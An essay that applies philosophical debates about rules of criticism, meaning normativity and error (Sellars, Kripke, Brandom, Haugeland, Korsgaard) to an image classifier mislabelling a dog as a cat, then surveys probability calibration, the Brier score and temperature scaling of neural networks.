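The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1969), in *Language as thought and as communication*, distinguished rules of action from rules of criticism. A rule of action concerns what someone ought to do, and she has to understand it to obey it. A rule of criticism concerns how something ought to be, such as that a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. Giromini (2023), in *Deberes de ser*, gives the general form of a rule of criticism: X ought to be in state E whenever such-and-such is the case. X can be a person or an object, and it need not have any concept of E, just as a clock that strikes correctly has no concept of a quarter hour.

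Sellars held that every rule of criticism implies a rule of action for someone. For example, if a clock ought to strike, whoever repairs it ought to make it strike. Giromini describes this as a division of labour, in which the clock's behaviour is correct or incorrect but praise and blame go to the person responsible for it.

Sellars wanted rules that can apply to something that doesn't understand them, because if learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would have to understand the rules first, and for that she would already need a language. In 1954 he compared language with the card game canasta. People may play canasta today because others once wrote down the rules and published them, but the first language could not have started that way.

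A child ought to say "red" when she sees something red, long before she knows the rule. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, describes how she learns to. Her parents reinforce utterances that fit the pattern and discourage those that don't. They reason that trainees ought to behave this way, so trainers ought to do whatever is likely to bring it about. Sellars calls the result pattern-governed behaviour and compares it with the dances of bees, which natural selection produced. The child does not decide to say "This is red", so her utterance isn't an action in his sense. He thinks it can still be correct or incorrect, just as it can be correct to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved, although nobody feels sorrow by deciding to.

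### What the clock implies for a classifier

Sellars's account applies almost directly to training a classifier. Developers decide that photographs of dogs ought to be classified as "dog", and infer that they ought to choose data and a loss that will probably have this effect. The training algorithm then provides the reinforcement. On Sellars's account, "cat" is an incorrect output for a photograph of a dog, even if the classifier understands nothing. Von Wright had left open whether remarks about what a good hammer should be like express norms. Sellars would answer that they do, and that the people who make and mend hammers are the ones who ought to act on them.

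An output can be incorrect on this account even when nobody has failed in a duty. The trainers' duty is to do what is likely to produce the pattern, and they may have fulfilled it even if the model labels a doctored image of a panda "gibbon". This fits Rathkopf and Heinrichs's view that engineers are not culpable for errors so strange that nobody could have anticipated them.

The account also limits what can count as a standard. Giromini notes that rules of criticism can cover anything except what people have no power to change. If nobody can influence a river, nobody can have a duty to make it flood by the first of May, so there is no rule that it ought to. The same seems to hold for the program that has to read pets' birthdays from photographs. Since nobody could build one that got them right, there is no rule that its label ought to be the animal's birthday. There can be a rule that it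 ought to leave the label blank, because developers could make it do that. A wrong birthday is then false, but the program breaks the rule by guessing at all.

Whether a clock ought to strike is a different matter from whether it is reasonable for somebody to make it strike. Sellars analysed ordinary duties in terms of reasonable intentions. In Giromini's example, Paula ought to write down how she feels, either because her therapy requires it or because she belongs to a group of writers who have committed to doing so together. It might likewise be reasonable for a watchmaker to intend to make a clock strike, because he wants his fee. But Giromini points out that if he made it strike when it wasn't reasonable for him to intend this, the clock would still be working correctly. The clock's standard still depends partly on people. If the owner is a light sleeper and has the chime disconnected,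 silence at a quarter past is no longer a fault.

Rules of criticism apply to people as well as to simple things. Someone who ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved also ought to make sure that she does, by working on her own reactions. In Sellars's story, the child also eventually learns to talk about her own sentences and criticise them, and so becomes able to train herself. A competent bookkeeper then differs from a clock largely in that she has to keep herself in order, which is why we reproach her for writing 13.

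### From "correct" to "ought"

Another argument that outputs are subject to norms starts from what they mean. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the literature on Kripke, Boghossian (1989) observes that if "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things. He takes this to imply "a whole set of normative truths about my behaviour with that expression". If so, we must be able to work out how a word should be used from whatever gives it its meaning. Kripke thought dispositions failed this test.

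Colin McGinn read Kripke as saying that using a word correctly means using it with the same meaning as before. Boghossian replied that this requirement was too easy to meet, since any theory, however crazy, would satisfy it by assigning the word some meaning at each moment. A classifier with fixed parameters would also meet it, whether or not its labels were right.

Boghossian allows two views of correct use, one on which it is true use and another on which it is warranted use. The classifier's label "cat" is false of the dog, but it may be warranted if nine in ten such labels are right and nothing in the photograph distinguishes the dog from a cat. Anyone who says that the classifier broke a norm has to say which one, since it may have broken only one.

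The most disputed step is the one from "correct" to "ought". Anandi Hattiangadi rejected it in a 2006 article and in her book *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), as did Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). They agree that meaningful words have conditions of correct application, which hardly anyone in the debate denies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But in their view these conditions may only sort uses into two groups, such as true and false. If a fairground ride admits only people taller than 1.2 metres, a child of 1.1 metres doesn't meet the standard, but she hasn't done anything she ought not to. If "correct" works like "tall enough", then applying "cat" to a dog can be incorrect without anyone or anything breaking a rule.

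Lies are a problem for the view that the meaning of words obliges speakers to use them in certain ways. Suppose a woman hides a friend and tells the men chasing him that he has gone to the station. The lie works only if her sentence keeps its ordinary meaning. If that meaning obliged her to use the sentence only when it was true, she would be breaking an obligation by lying to save him. Daniel Whiting replies that such obligations exist but that stronger ones can override them. His critics can ask what the extra obligation explains, since an ordinary duty not to deceive already accounts for what is wrong with most lies.

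Glüer and Wikforss also argue that a rule to believe only what is true could not guide anybody. To apply it to the belief that it is raining, a person would first have to decide whether it is raining, and would then already have the belief. A classifier could not use the rule "output 'dog' only for dogs" either, since it would first have to classify the photograph. But its developers can apply the rule to its outputs, because they already have labels to compare them with.

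These objections concern norms that are supposed to follow from what a word already means. Glüer and Wikforss distinguish these from norms that give a word its meaning, which are the kind Sellars's trainers enforce. Even if Hattiangadi is right that "correct" prescribes nothing, parents would still have been under an "ought" when they taught their daughter to say "red". By 2005 Boghossian was also criticizing the claim that meaning is normative.

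### An "ought" with a condition

If correctness only sorts answers into correct and incorrect, an "ought" can still come from a further aim. The woman in Kripke's example ought to answer 125 if she wants to give the sum. Kripke may never have meant more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports first-hand that he said in a 2021 seminar that he had meant only a conditional prescription. The remark is weak evidence about a book published almost forty years earlier, but it fits the wording of 1982, when he wrote that the woman should answer 125 if she intends to accord with what she meant. Boghossian's first statement of the point includes a similar condition. Much of the later argument about unconditional obligations may therefore have been about a claim that Kripke didn't make.

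Some philosophers think that even a conditional "ought" sets meaning apart from natural facts. Rain gives people who want to stay dry a reason to take an umbrella, but rain could fall on a planet where nobody minded getting wet. Claudine Verheggen holds that facts about meaning are different because their conditional implications are essential to them. The woman cannot mean plus by "+" unless it is also true that she ought to answer 125 if she is to use the sign with that meaning. On this view, anyone who says that the classifier's label means cat has already accepted something about how it should be used, although the "ought" still depends on somebody aiming to use the label with that meaning.

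On the theory of "ought" in Finlay's *Oughts and Ends* (2021), a conditional "ought" may require very little. Finlay takes the basic use to be predictive, as in "the bus ought to be here by two", and explains it in terms of probability. Adding "in order that" turns a prediction into advice. "In order that the album end up sorted by animal, the classifier ought to output 'dog'" would then mean roughly that, if the album does end up sorted, the classifier will most likely have output "dog". That can be true even if nobody wants the album sorted. Using the predictive "ought", an engineer who knows the classifier well might instead look at a small dog on a sofa and say that the classifier ought to output "cat", meaning only that she expects it to.

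The users aim to sort the album, and the developers presumably share that aim. It is harder to say whether the classifier does. Training gave it a tendency to produce labels that match the animals, but it has an equally stable tendency to label small dogs on sofas "cat", and nobody thinks that this is one of its aims. Even if the classifier did aim to sort the album, an incorrect label would be a bad means to that end, but it wouldn't follow that the classifier deserved reproach.

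### Gibbard's defence of the normative reading

Allan Gibbard defended a stronger view in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012). He argued that to say what someone means by a sentence is partly to say when she ought to accept it. If she means plus by "+", she ought to accept "68 + 57 = 125", whatever else she wants. His "ought" depends on a person's evidence rather than directly on the truth, so a juror who believes a false statement on excellent evidence believes what she ought to.

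Gibbard explained the "ought" by plans. To judge that the juror ought to believe the statement is, roughly, to plan to believe it if one were in her situation with her evidence. Because a plan is a state of the person making the judgment, he could hold that the concept of meaning is normative without adding anything non-natural to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this explanation is circular. A philosopher who explains moral judgments by plans can use facts about what is pleasant, because those aren't moral facts. Gibbard, however, has to use plans to explain meaning, and a plan already has content, because something must count as carrying it out.

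On Gibbard's view, a user who says that the classifier's label means cat is planning to accept "cat" only on evidence of a cat. If she is planning for herself as a reader of the labels, the "ought" applies to her, and it isn't clear what it would mean for her to plan for being the classifier. Because the "ought" depends on evidence, a classifier that could see only a rounded furry outline on a cushion might have given the label it ought to have given, even though the label was false.

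If any such "ought" is real, machines are not exempt from it merely because they are physical. Papineau (1999) accepts that there are norms of judgment, meaning true statements about how people ought to judge, but argues that they create no special problem for those who think that everything belongs to the natural world. If he is right, the bookkeeper can fall under norms of judgment even though her brain obeys the laws of chemistry. The difference between her and the classifier would then have to lie in how each is organised or what each can do.

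### Parrots and iron

Several philosophers have tried to say what that something is. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), argued that it can't be a regularity in behaviour. Any finite run of performances fits many regularities, as the woman's past sums fit both plus and quus. The classifier's outputs also fit many, so nobody can find its mistakes by looking for departures from *the* regularity.

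Brandom thought that norms depend on people treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect, for instance by correcting or punishing each other. He also thought that people can punish incorrectly, so a community's punishing something doesn't by itself make it wrong. He therefore expected a full explanation of norms to mention norms at every stage.

Brandom holds that responding reliably to something is not enough for having a concept of it. Iron rusts in damp air and so, in a sense, sorts environments into damp and dry. A parrot may learn to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea 2018) quotes Brandom's remark that the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". He concludes that the parrot has no concept of red. Sellars had similarly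 distinguished describing a thing from merely labelling it. A description has implications, so someone who calls a wire copper is committed to its conducting electricity.

An image classifier seems at first to do better than the parrot, since its probabilities have to add up to 1 and a higher figure for "cat" leaves less for "dog". That looks like treating the labels as incompatible. But the same arithmetic sets "missile" against "projectile missile", two of the overlapping labels that the reviewers of ImageNet merged, although anything that is a projectile missile is also a missile. The classifier treats all its labels as rivals because its designers built the output that way. Its arithmetic would be no different if the labels were the names of colours or of saints. (Language models do produce sentences that connect "scarlet" with "red", so the parrot is a less obvious comparison for them.)

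Sellars and Brandom disagreed about who has to supply the justification for a report. O'Shea explains that Sellars required a person who reports that something is red to have some grasp of her own reliability in such conditions. Brandom allowed somebody else to vouch for her. Similarly, an engineer who knows how often the classifier is right could infer from its output that there is probably a cat in the photograph. But then the engineer, not the classifier, has made a claim about a cat, and she has to take it back if the animal is a dog.

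### Insisting on how things are

John Haugeland required more than inferences. In *Truth and Rule-Following*, an essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998), he argued that chess players have to insist on the rules as well as know them, because someone who accepted any arrangement of the pieces would not be playing chess. If a player finds her opponent's rook on a square it could not have reached, she can't just play on. She has to conclude that something went wrong, perhaps that she misread the position, someone knocked the table, or her opponent cheated.

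Haugeland extended this to science. Researchers treat some results as impossible, and when one seems to occur they check their instruments, then their methods, and finally, perhaps, the theory that ruled it out. He thought only someone who refuses to let such conflicts stand can be right or wrong about objects, because only for her is there a difference between how things are and how she takes them to be. Lange similarly contrasts physicists, who commit themselves beforehand, with the runner who always finds an excuse.

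A simple classifier fails this test. Suppose it gets two photographs of the same dog, taken a second apart, and outputs "cat" for one and "dog" for the other. Anyone told that both photographs show the same animal would think one of the labels had to be wrong. The classifier doesn't detect the conflict, because it processes each photograph separately.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, applied these ideas to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for the calculation and pattern-matching that AI systems of the time did, and at which they could be far better than people. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world. A system with judgment can distinguish a dog from its own representation of the dog, and gives up the representation if the dog turns out to be different. Smith thought the systems he discussed had no judgment, but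 he didn't claim that no machine could ever have it. His standard doesn't depend on how good those systems were. If a system only reckons, its false output doesn't matter to the system, though it may be a serious error for the people who use it.

It is hard to know what would show that a system had met this demand. An engineer could easily add a routine that compares the labels for successive photographs and reruns the classifier when they conflict. Haugeland would probably have said that the routine doesn't care which label is right. He may have been correct, but then checking and revising are not enough, and a defender of the demand needs to say what else to look for. Otherwise, a critic could reject any machine's behaviour as evidence and accept the same behaviour from a person.

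### Whether one has to be able to break a norm

Kant thought that "ought" would not apply to a being that could not fall short. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard applied a similar condition to the principle that people ought to take the means to their ends. A man might say he wants to get fit but never exercise. If his real ends are simply the ones he acts on, he never wanted to get fit, so he has not broken the principle. Nobody else could ever break it either. Korsgaard concluded that the principle could not guide anyone in that case, and that a theory of practical reason has to allow for people violating it.

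Douglas Lavin examined this condition, which he called the error constraint, in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004). A principle must plausibly rule something out, but the constraint also requires that an agent subject to the principle be capable of doing what it rules out. Lavin doubted that philosophers had given good enough reasons for this further claim. It seems that someone who could never get a sum wrong would still be adding correctly.

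Mislabelling a dog doesn't show whether a classifier meets the constraint. In one sense the classifier can violate the rule about labels, since its output conflicts with it. In another sense it could not have done otherwise, since its parameters and the photograph fixed the result. Korsgaard is interested in agents who can recognise what a principle requires of them and still fail to do it, out of weakness, distraction or defiance. The conflict between the classifier's output and the rule gives no reason to think that the classifier was in a position to follow the rule and didn't.

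### People and animals who err without reflecting

All these demands may be too strong. We say that a dog is wrong when it barks at its reflection in a window, and we say the same of a toddler who calls a sheep "doggy" and an adult who misreads a clock by an hour. Yet none of them is thinking about standards, and the dog presumably never does.

Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, argues that using language requires guidance by a standard, but representation in general does not. People normally use words intentionally, so it makes sense to ask what guided a speaker and whether it justified what she said. But not every mental representation can be an intentional action, because a person has to represent things before she can act intentionally at all. When she sees an object as a table, she doesn't follow a rule for seeing tables. If Reiland is right, a state can literally misrepresent something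 even if nobody was guided by a standard in producing it.

Reiland retells a puzzle from Boghossian's later work about a man who has a rule to answer every email as soon as it arrives. To apply the rule, he has to notice that an email has arrived and infer that he should answer it. If making an inference is itself a matter of following a rule, such as "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'", then he needs another inference to apply that rule, and so on forever. Boghossian thought the best way out was to treat following a rule as something basic that we can't explain in terms of inference, while others deny that people follow rules when they infer. On either view, even a man who follows a rule deliberately takes some steps without consulting anything, so a philosopher who says that a classifier can't err because it consulted no standard would have to say that he can't err at those steps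 either.

Hannah Ginsborg requires more than a bare disposition but less than reflection on a rule. According to Ginsborg, a child who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 is disposed both to write 8 and to take 8 as appropriate after what came before. Ginsborg calls this attitude primitive because the child doesn't need a rule to have it. It is supposed to distinguish the child from an automaton, which might write the same numbers without any sense that they fitted.

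Reiland reports several objections to Ginsborg's account. A sceptic like Kripke's could ask why the child takes 8 to be correct and not "quorrect", which means correct until a certain date and not correct afterwards. Ginsborg answers that correctness is a special case that doesn't allow such variants, but Reiland thinks she needs to say more. Olivia Sultanescu raises the case of a man who sees a work of art that looks exactly like a table and says "This is a table." He responds as he is disposed to and takes his response to be correct, but he is mistaken. Reiland replies that the man has made a factual mistake, not a linguistic one, because he used "table" with its usual meaning and was wrong about the object. Reiland's own worry is that a man who sees a table and calls it an artwork to deceive someone uses "artwork" with its usual meaning without exercising either of the dispositions Ginsborg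 describes.

Engineers can recalibrate the classifier's confidence of 0.9 without changing its label, which counts against treating that figure as a primitive sense that the label fits. If we did treat it that way, the classifier would be like Sultanescu's man, who is satisfied with a false answer. The attitude Ginsborg describes could therefore make an error more fully the classifier's own, but the label would be false without it too.

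Reiland's distinction also raises a question about the label itself. A person who calls a dog "cat" may have taken it for a cat, or she may be a learner of English who recognised the dog but mixed up the words. To tell which description fits a classifier, we would need to find a state that represents the animal and comes between the photograph and the label. Researchers might find one in a large network, and might even discover that the network had represented a dog before it output "cat". A small classifier may have no such state, in which case neither description fits.

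### Error and responsibility

Some philosophers would say that Brandom, Haugeland, Smith and Korsgaard have described what it takes to be responsible for an error, and that a creature or a machine can make one without meeting those conditions. Excuses support this view, because excusing someone for a mistake presupposes that she made one. If a bookkeeper writes 13 for 7 plus 5 because a doctor has given her the wrong drug, we don't blame her, but the entry is still a mistake and somebody still has to correct it.

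Brandom and Haugeland could answer that this example depends on what the bookkeeper is like on other days. The marks she makes under the drug still count as sums because she normally corrects her sums and cares whether they are right. In their view, a thing that never had such abilities produces only marks, however useful the marks are to others. This claim is about meaning as well as blame, and it conflicts with the theories on which selection or learning can give a state its content. If one of those theories is true, the classifier's own history can give its label a meaning, so the label can be false even though the classifier is not responsible for it. If Haugeland is right, the label can be false only because people give it a meaning, as they do with a timetable.

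Sellars's child is an intermediate case. He says that at first we describe her noises as words only "by courtesy and anticipation", because she hasn't yet learned how they work in the language. Her parents nevertheless correct her from the start, and on his account they are applying a real standard when they do. The courtesy makes sense because she will normally go on to correct herself. A classifier with fixed parameters won't do this, so anyone who extends the same courtesy to it needs a different reason. The most obvious one is that people read its labels as words.

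## Calibration and accuracy in probability forecasts, since 1950

People read the classifier's "cat" as a word and the accompanying 0.9 as a forecast. Meteorologists have had a widely accepted way to score such forecasts since 1950. Their score measures error in a statistical sense that is older than computers and doesn't imply fault.

### Errors without fault

An astronomer who measures a star's position three times might get 10.1, 10.3 and 10.8 seconds of arc. At most one reading can be right, although she was equally careful each time. According to Campolo, observers once chose the reading they trusted most, for example because the weather had been best that night. From the late sixteenth century they began averaging the readings instead. Around 1800 the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed a more general rule, which is to choose the value that minimizes the sum of the squared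 errors. Here that value is the average, 10.4. The errors are then −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, and their squares add up to 0.26, but these errors don't mean that the astronomer did anything wrong.

In the nineteenth century the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed that measurements of people's bodies and counts of crimes spread around their averages much as astronomers' errors did. He came to treat the average as a real type, which turned a statistical summary into a standard that people could fall short of. Later statisticians abandoned this view and treated the spread of heights in a population as real variation rather than error.

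Machine learning researchers again measured error against a standard, though of a different kind. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron in the 1950s, defined error as the difference between a network's response and the desired one. In *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* (2026), Campolo interprets the word "desired" as a shift from uncertainty about facts towards norms. An astronomer estimates a star's unknown true position from her readings, whereas developers already have their targets and adjust the network to fit them. Campolo recalls that sources in statistics and computer science mainly treated error as "a quantity to be minimized". That description fits both cases, so we can't tell from the statistical term alone whether an error is a failure. We also need to know what the error is measured from and why anyone wants it to be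 small.

### Scoring a forecaster

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published his score in 1950. Let p be the forecast probability of rain, and let o be 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one. The penalty for the day is (p − o)², and the Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. (Brier also added the penalty for "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on a share p of the days for which she says p, for every value p that she uses. In symbols, P(rain | forecast = p) = p. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 0.5 every day. Forecaster B says 0.9 on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 0.1 on the other 50, of which 5 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's Brier score is 0.25 and B's is 0.09.

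In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, averaged over all days. Despite the name, a lower figure is better, and a calibrated forecaster scores 0.
- Resolution is the squared gap between those same frequencies and the overall frequency of rain, again averaged over all days. It is high if a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.
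- Uncertainty is the overall frequency of rain multiplied by the overall frequency of dry days. It depends only on the weather.

The table adds forecaster C, who says 1 whenever B says 0.9 and 0 whenever B says 0.1.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
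| C | 1 or 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Forecaster C is overconfident and therefore miscalibrated, but C's forecasts are much more accurate than those of forecaster A, who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain. A is calibrated, so if miscalibration were the only possible fault in a forecaster, A would have none. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, mentions such forecasters to show that calibration isn't enough to make forecasts good.

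### The dry days

On five days B gave rain a probability of 0.9 and it stayed dry. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, thinks a meteorologist in this position has no reason to be ashamed, because one day's weather makes his forecast neither correct nor incorrect. Dawid, by contrast, thinks it is usually better to regard a probability as an estimate of the event itself, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. On that reading, B's forecast missed by 0.9 on each of those days. Its penalty was 0.81 and A's was 0.25, so A was more accurate on those days.

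These views are compatible, because a reasonable forecast can be inaccurate. Van Fraassen compares a forecast with a decision to spend the evening at a play. The reviews and how much money and time one had determine whether the decision was reasonable, and the performance determines whether it was vindicated. If nothing that B could have known distinguished the five dry days from the 45 wet ones, 0.9 was the best forecast for all 50. A forecaster who says q when the chance of rain is 0.9 can expect a penalty of 0.9(1 − q)² + 0.1q², which is 0.25 if she says 0.5, 0.10 if she says 1, and lowest, at 0.09, if she says 0.9. Statisticians call a score like this proper, because a forecaster expects to do best by announcing her real opinion.

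But if the barometer was rising on exactly those five days and B never looked at it, 0.9 was a poor judgment, even though B is still perfectly calibrated.

B's forecast of 0.9 was therefore inaccurate and perhaps unreasonable, but not false. If B had also had to write "rain" or "dry" on a board each morning, the word would have been wrong on ten of the 100 days. The classifier's label is like that word, and its 0.9 is like B's forecast.

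It is harder to excuse the classifier than B by saying that the evidence supported 0.9, because anyone who looked at the photograph could probably have seen that the animal was a dog, whereas nobody could have seen the next day's rain in the morning sky. The excuse would require counting only part of what the photograph shows as the classifier's evidence, such as the furry outline that its parameters happen to pick up.

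### Which cases to group

*The calibration question* (1984) treats calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, not of her opinion about a particular event. Van Fraassen shows that if we applied it to a single event, such as rain on a given day, a forecaster would have to be certain of the correct outcome to be perfectly calibrated, because the frequency of rain on that day is either 1 or 0.

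Someone has to decide which cases to count together when checking calibration, and that decision can change the result. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100 per cent and 0 per cent and is always right, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are calibrated when all days are counted together. But it never rains on the day after a wet day, so the second forecaster is miscalibrated when those days are counted separately.

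Dawid lets critics test a forecaster on almost any selection of days, as long as they decide whether to include each day before they know its weather. Otherwise, they could select only the dry days, and every forecast that gave a chance of rain above zero would fail.

The same restriction applies to photographs. Suppose the classifier gave 100 pictures a confidence of 0.9, and ten of them show small dogs on sofas that it labelled "cat". A critic who picks out those ten shows that their labels are false, but not that 0.9 was the wrong figure, because she chose them for being pictures of dogs. She could instead select "small furry animals on sofas" without knowing their species. If there are 20 of these, ten cats and ten dogs, the classifier is right about half of them and about all of the other 80 pictures. Its 0.9 is then too high for the 20 and too low for the 80, although it is exactly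 right for all 100 together. How she groups the pictures therefore affects whether 0.9 is accurate, but not whether the ten dogs' labels are false.

Pooling can also hide a contradiction. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a forecaster gives the same three probabilities on each of 100 days: 0.3 for rain, 0.5 for rain or snow, and 0.3 for rain, snow or hail. It never rains, but it rains or snows on 50 days, and there is rain, snow or hail on 60. Of the 200 statements to which she gave 0.3, 60 are true, so she is perfectly calibrated. Yet she has said that rain, snow or hail is less likely than rain or snow, which is impossible.

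### What a forecaster can't see from inside

Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, would not notice if she were miscalibrated. Suppose that every evening she names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is as likely as not to exceed, taking into account everything she has learned, including how her earlier forecasts turned out. After several years, the maximum has exceeded her figure on 80 per cent of days. An onlooker would conclude that her figures are too low, but she regards the results as a series of independent tosses of a fair coin and has to put the 80 per cent down to an extraordinary run of chance.

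By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster who learns the results as she goes assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, on any selection of days that Dawid's rule permits. She can't coherently adjust her next figure to offset a bad record, because the figure was already supposed to allow for that record. If she says 0.5 and then corrects it to 0.8, she has given one event two probabilities on the same evidence.

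The forecaster can still learn, but only within her starting assumptions. In another of Dawid's examples, she assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain. After r wet days out of n, she gives the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If 30 of the first 100 days were wet, she says 31/102, or about 0.30. If the frequency of rain settles at some value, her forecasts will approach it. In Foster and Hart's alternating weather, however, her forecasts will settle near 0.5, and she will never discover the pattern because she assumes that the chance of rain is the same every day.

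Dawid regarded his result as a problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster is that confident in herself. Either way, it means the check has to come from someone who doesn't share the forecaster's assumptions. Dawid mentions the suggestion that people who use a forecast should transform it. If it has rained on only 20 per cent of the days for which a forecaster said 30 per cent, they can read her "30" as 20. This isn't incoherent, because the 30 was never their own opinion. A classifier with fixed parameters also needs an outside check, for the simpler reason that it never receives the results during use.

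### Calibration without knowledge

In a reply to Dawid, Oakes (1985) showed that no set of starting probabilities can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather. If it rains whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise, every forecast misses by at least 0.5. For example, it rains on all of the days given a 0.4 probability of rain, rather than on about 40% of them.

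Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomise can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the data. They present the problem as a game against Nature, in which Nature can always produce data on which the forecaster does badly if she may not randomise.

In rough outline, a simple procedure of this kind from later work has the forecaster record how often it rains after each probability she gives. Suppose it has rained on more than half of the days for which she said 0.5, and on fewer than 60 per cent of the days for which she said 0.6. She picks one of these two values at random for tomorrow. Rain would improve her record at 0.6 and worsen it at 0.5, and a dry day would do the opposite. If she picks between them with suitable odds, the expected improvement and damage almost cancel out, whether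 it rains or not. Over many days her forecasts become calibrated, even though she bases them only on her past record and not on any weather observations that might help predict rain.

*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that the guarantee holds only if whoever controls the event can't see the forecast before acting. Someone who sees it first can always make it wrong. Weather doesn't react to forecasts, but a shopper who saw a prediction of what she was about to buy might buy something else.

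Foster and Hart think Foster and Vohra's result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. Calibrated forecasts can still contain information, as B's do, but we learn that from B's resolution. A good calibration record alone is no evidence that a person or a model can tell wet days from dry ones, or cats from dogs.

### Calibration and accuracy as standards for belief

Philosophers have asked whether calibration could be for degrees of belief what truth is for plain beliefs. Van Fraassen thought it could, and he used it to explain why a person's probabilities ought to obey the laws of probability. He imagines being in Toronto on a cold, overcast December day. According to the almanac, about one day in five has precipitation, so he gives precipitation a probability of 1/5. Then he looks out of the window and gives snow a probability of 1/3. Since snow is a kind of precipitation, he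 can't be right to think it more likely than precipitation.

Van Fraassen holds that an opinion is unreasonable if nothing that happens could vindicate it, and he takes vindication to be calibration. If a forecaster gave snow a probability of one third and precipitation a probability of one fifth on many days, he could be calibrated only if it snowed on a third of those days and there was precipitation on a fifth of them, which is impossible because snow is precipitation. Van Fraassen proved more generally that a person's probabilities could come arbitrarily close to calibration, over enough cases that she would treat alike, if and only if they obey the probability calculus.

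Teddy Seidenfeld objected in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is a poor standard in both the long run and the short run. In the long run it can't be used to choose between rival opinions, because every coherent forecaster is already sure that she will be calibrated. In the short run it gives her a reason to misstate her views. Suppose she has given rain a probability of 0.9 on nine days, all of them wet, and is almost certain that tomorrow will be dry. If she says 0.9 again and the day is dry, it will have rained on nine of the ten days, so she will be perfectly calibrated. A norm that required only calibration would favour this forecast, although she doesn't believe it. The Brier score would not, because on a dry day the penalty is 0.81 for saying 0.9 and only 0.0025 for an honest 0.05.

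The philosopher James Joyce replaced calibration with accuracy in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). For him, a degree of belief is better the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true and to 0 if it is false. He argued that if someone's probabilities break the laws of probability, another set of probabilities would be more accurate however things turn out. In the Toronto case, giving 4/15 to both precipitation and snow is one such alternative. The table shows the sum of the two penalties.

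| Weather | 1/5 for precipitation, 1/3 for snow | 4/15 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.084 | 1.076 |
| Rain but no snow | 0.751 | 0.609 |
| Dry | 0.151 | 0.142 |

The first pair of opinions is worse in every row, so a person can tell it is defective before she knows the weather. Richard Pettigrew built a larger theory on this idea in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). In his theory, accuracy is the only fundamental source of value in a degree of belief, and calibration remains as one component of accuracy.

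Neither philosopher concludes that people are unreasonable whenever they are inaccurate. On one of B's five dry days, someone who had said 0.1 on a whim would have been far more accurate than B, but nobody should have copied him. Whether an opinion is reasonable depends on whether another would be more accurate in every case, or on whether the person can expect another to be more accurate given her evidence. An accuracy theorist can therefore say without further argument that the classifier's 0.9 for "cat" was far from the truth. To call it irrational, she would have to treat it as an opinion formed on evidence, which the arithmetic of the score does not require.

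### Classifiers from 2017 to 2026

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied the definition of calibration to classifiers, replacing "it rains" with "the label is right". They found that newer networks were overconfident. They divided a network's outputs into 15 groups by confidence, took the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right labels, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average, the expected calibration error, was 16.53 per cent for a network with 110 layers that sorted small pictures into 100 classes. It was 4.85 per cent for a much older and smaller kind of network on the same pictures, although that network got more labels wrong.

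A network's overconfidence probably comes from its training. Once it labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability on the right label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss for that picture from 0.105 to 0.010. The network then becomes overconfident about new pictures, which it mislabels more often than the training pictures. Guo and colleagues observed this in one training run. Late in training, the share of new pictures the network labelled wrongly fell from 29 to 27 per cent, while its loss on new pictures rose and its calibration worsened.

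They found that a very simple repair, temperature scaling, worked best on most of their data. A network computes a raw score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before that step. If the raw scores are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "toad", the probability of "cat" is 0.87 without scaling and 0.67 with T = 2. Engineers choose T using labelled pictures kept out of training. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent. It did not change any labels, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest.

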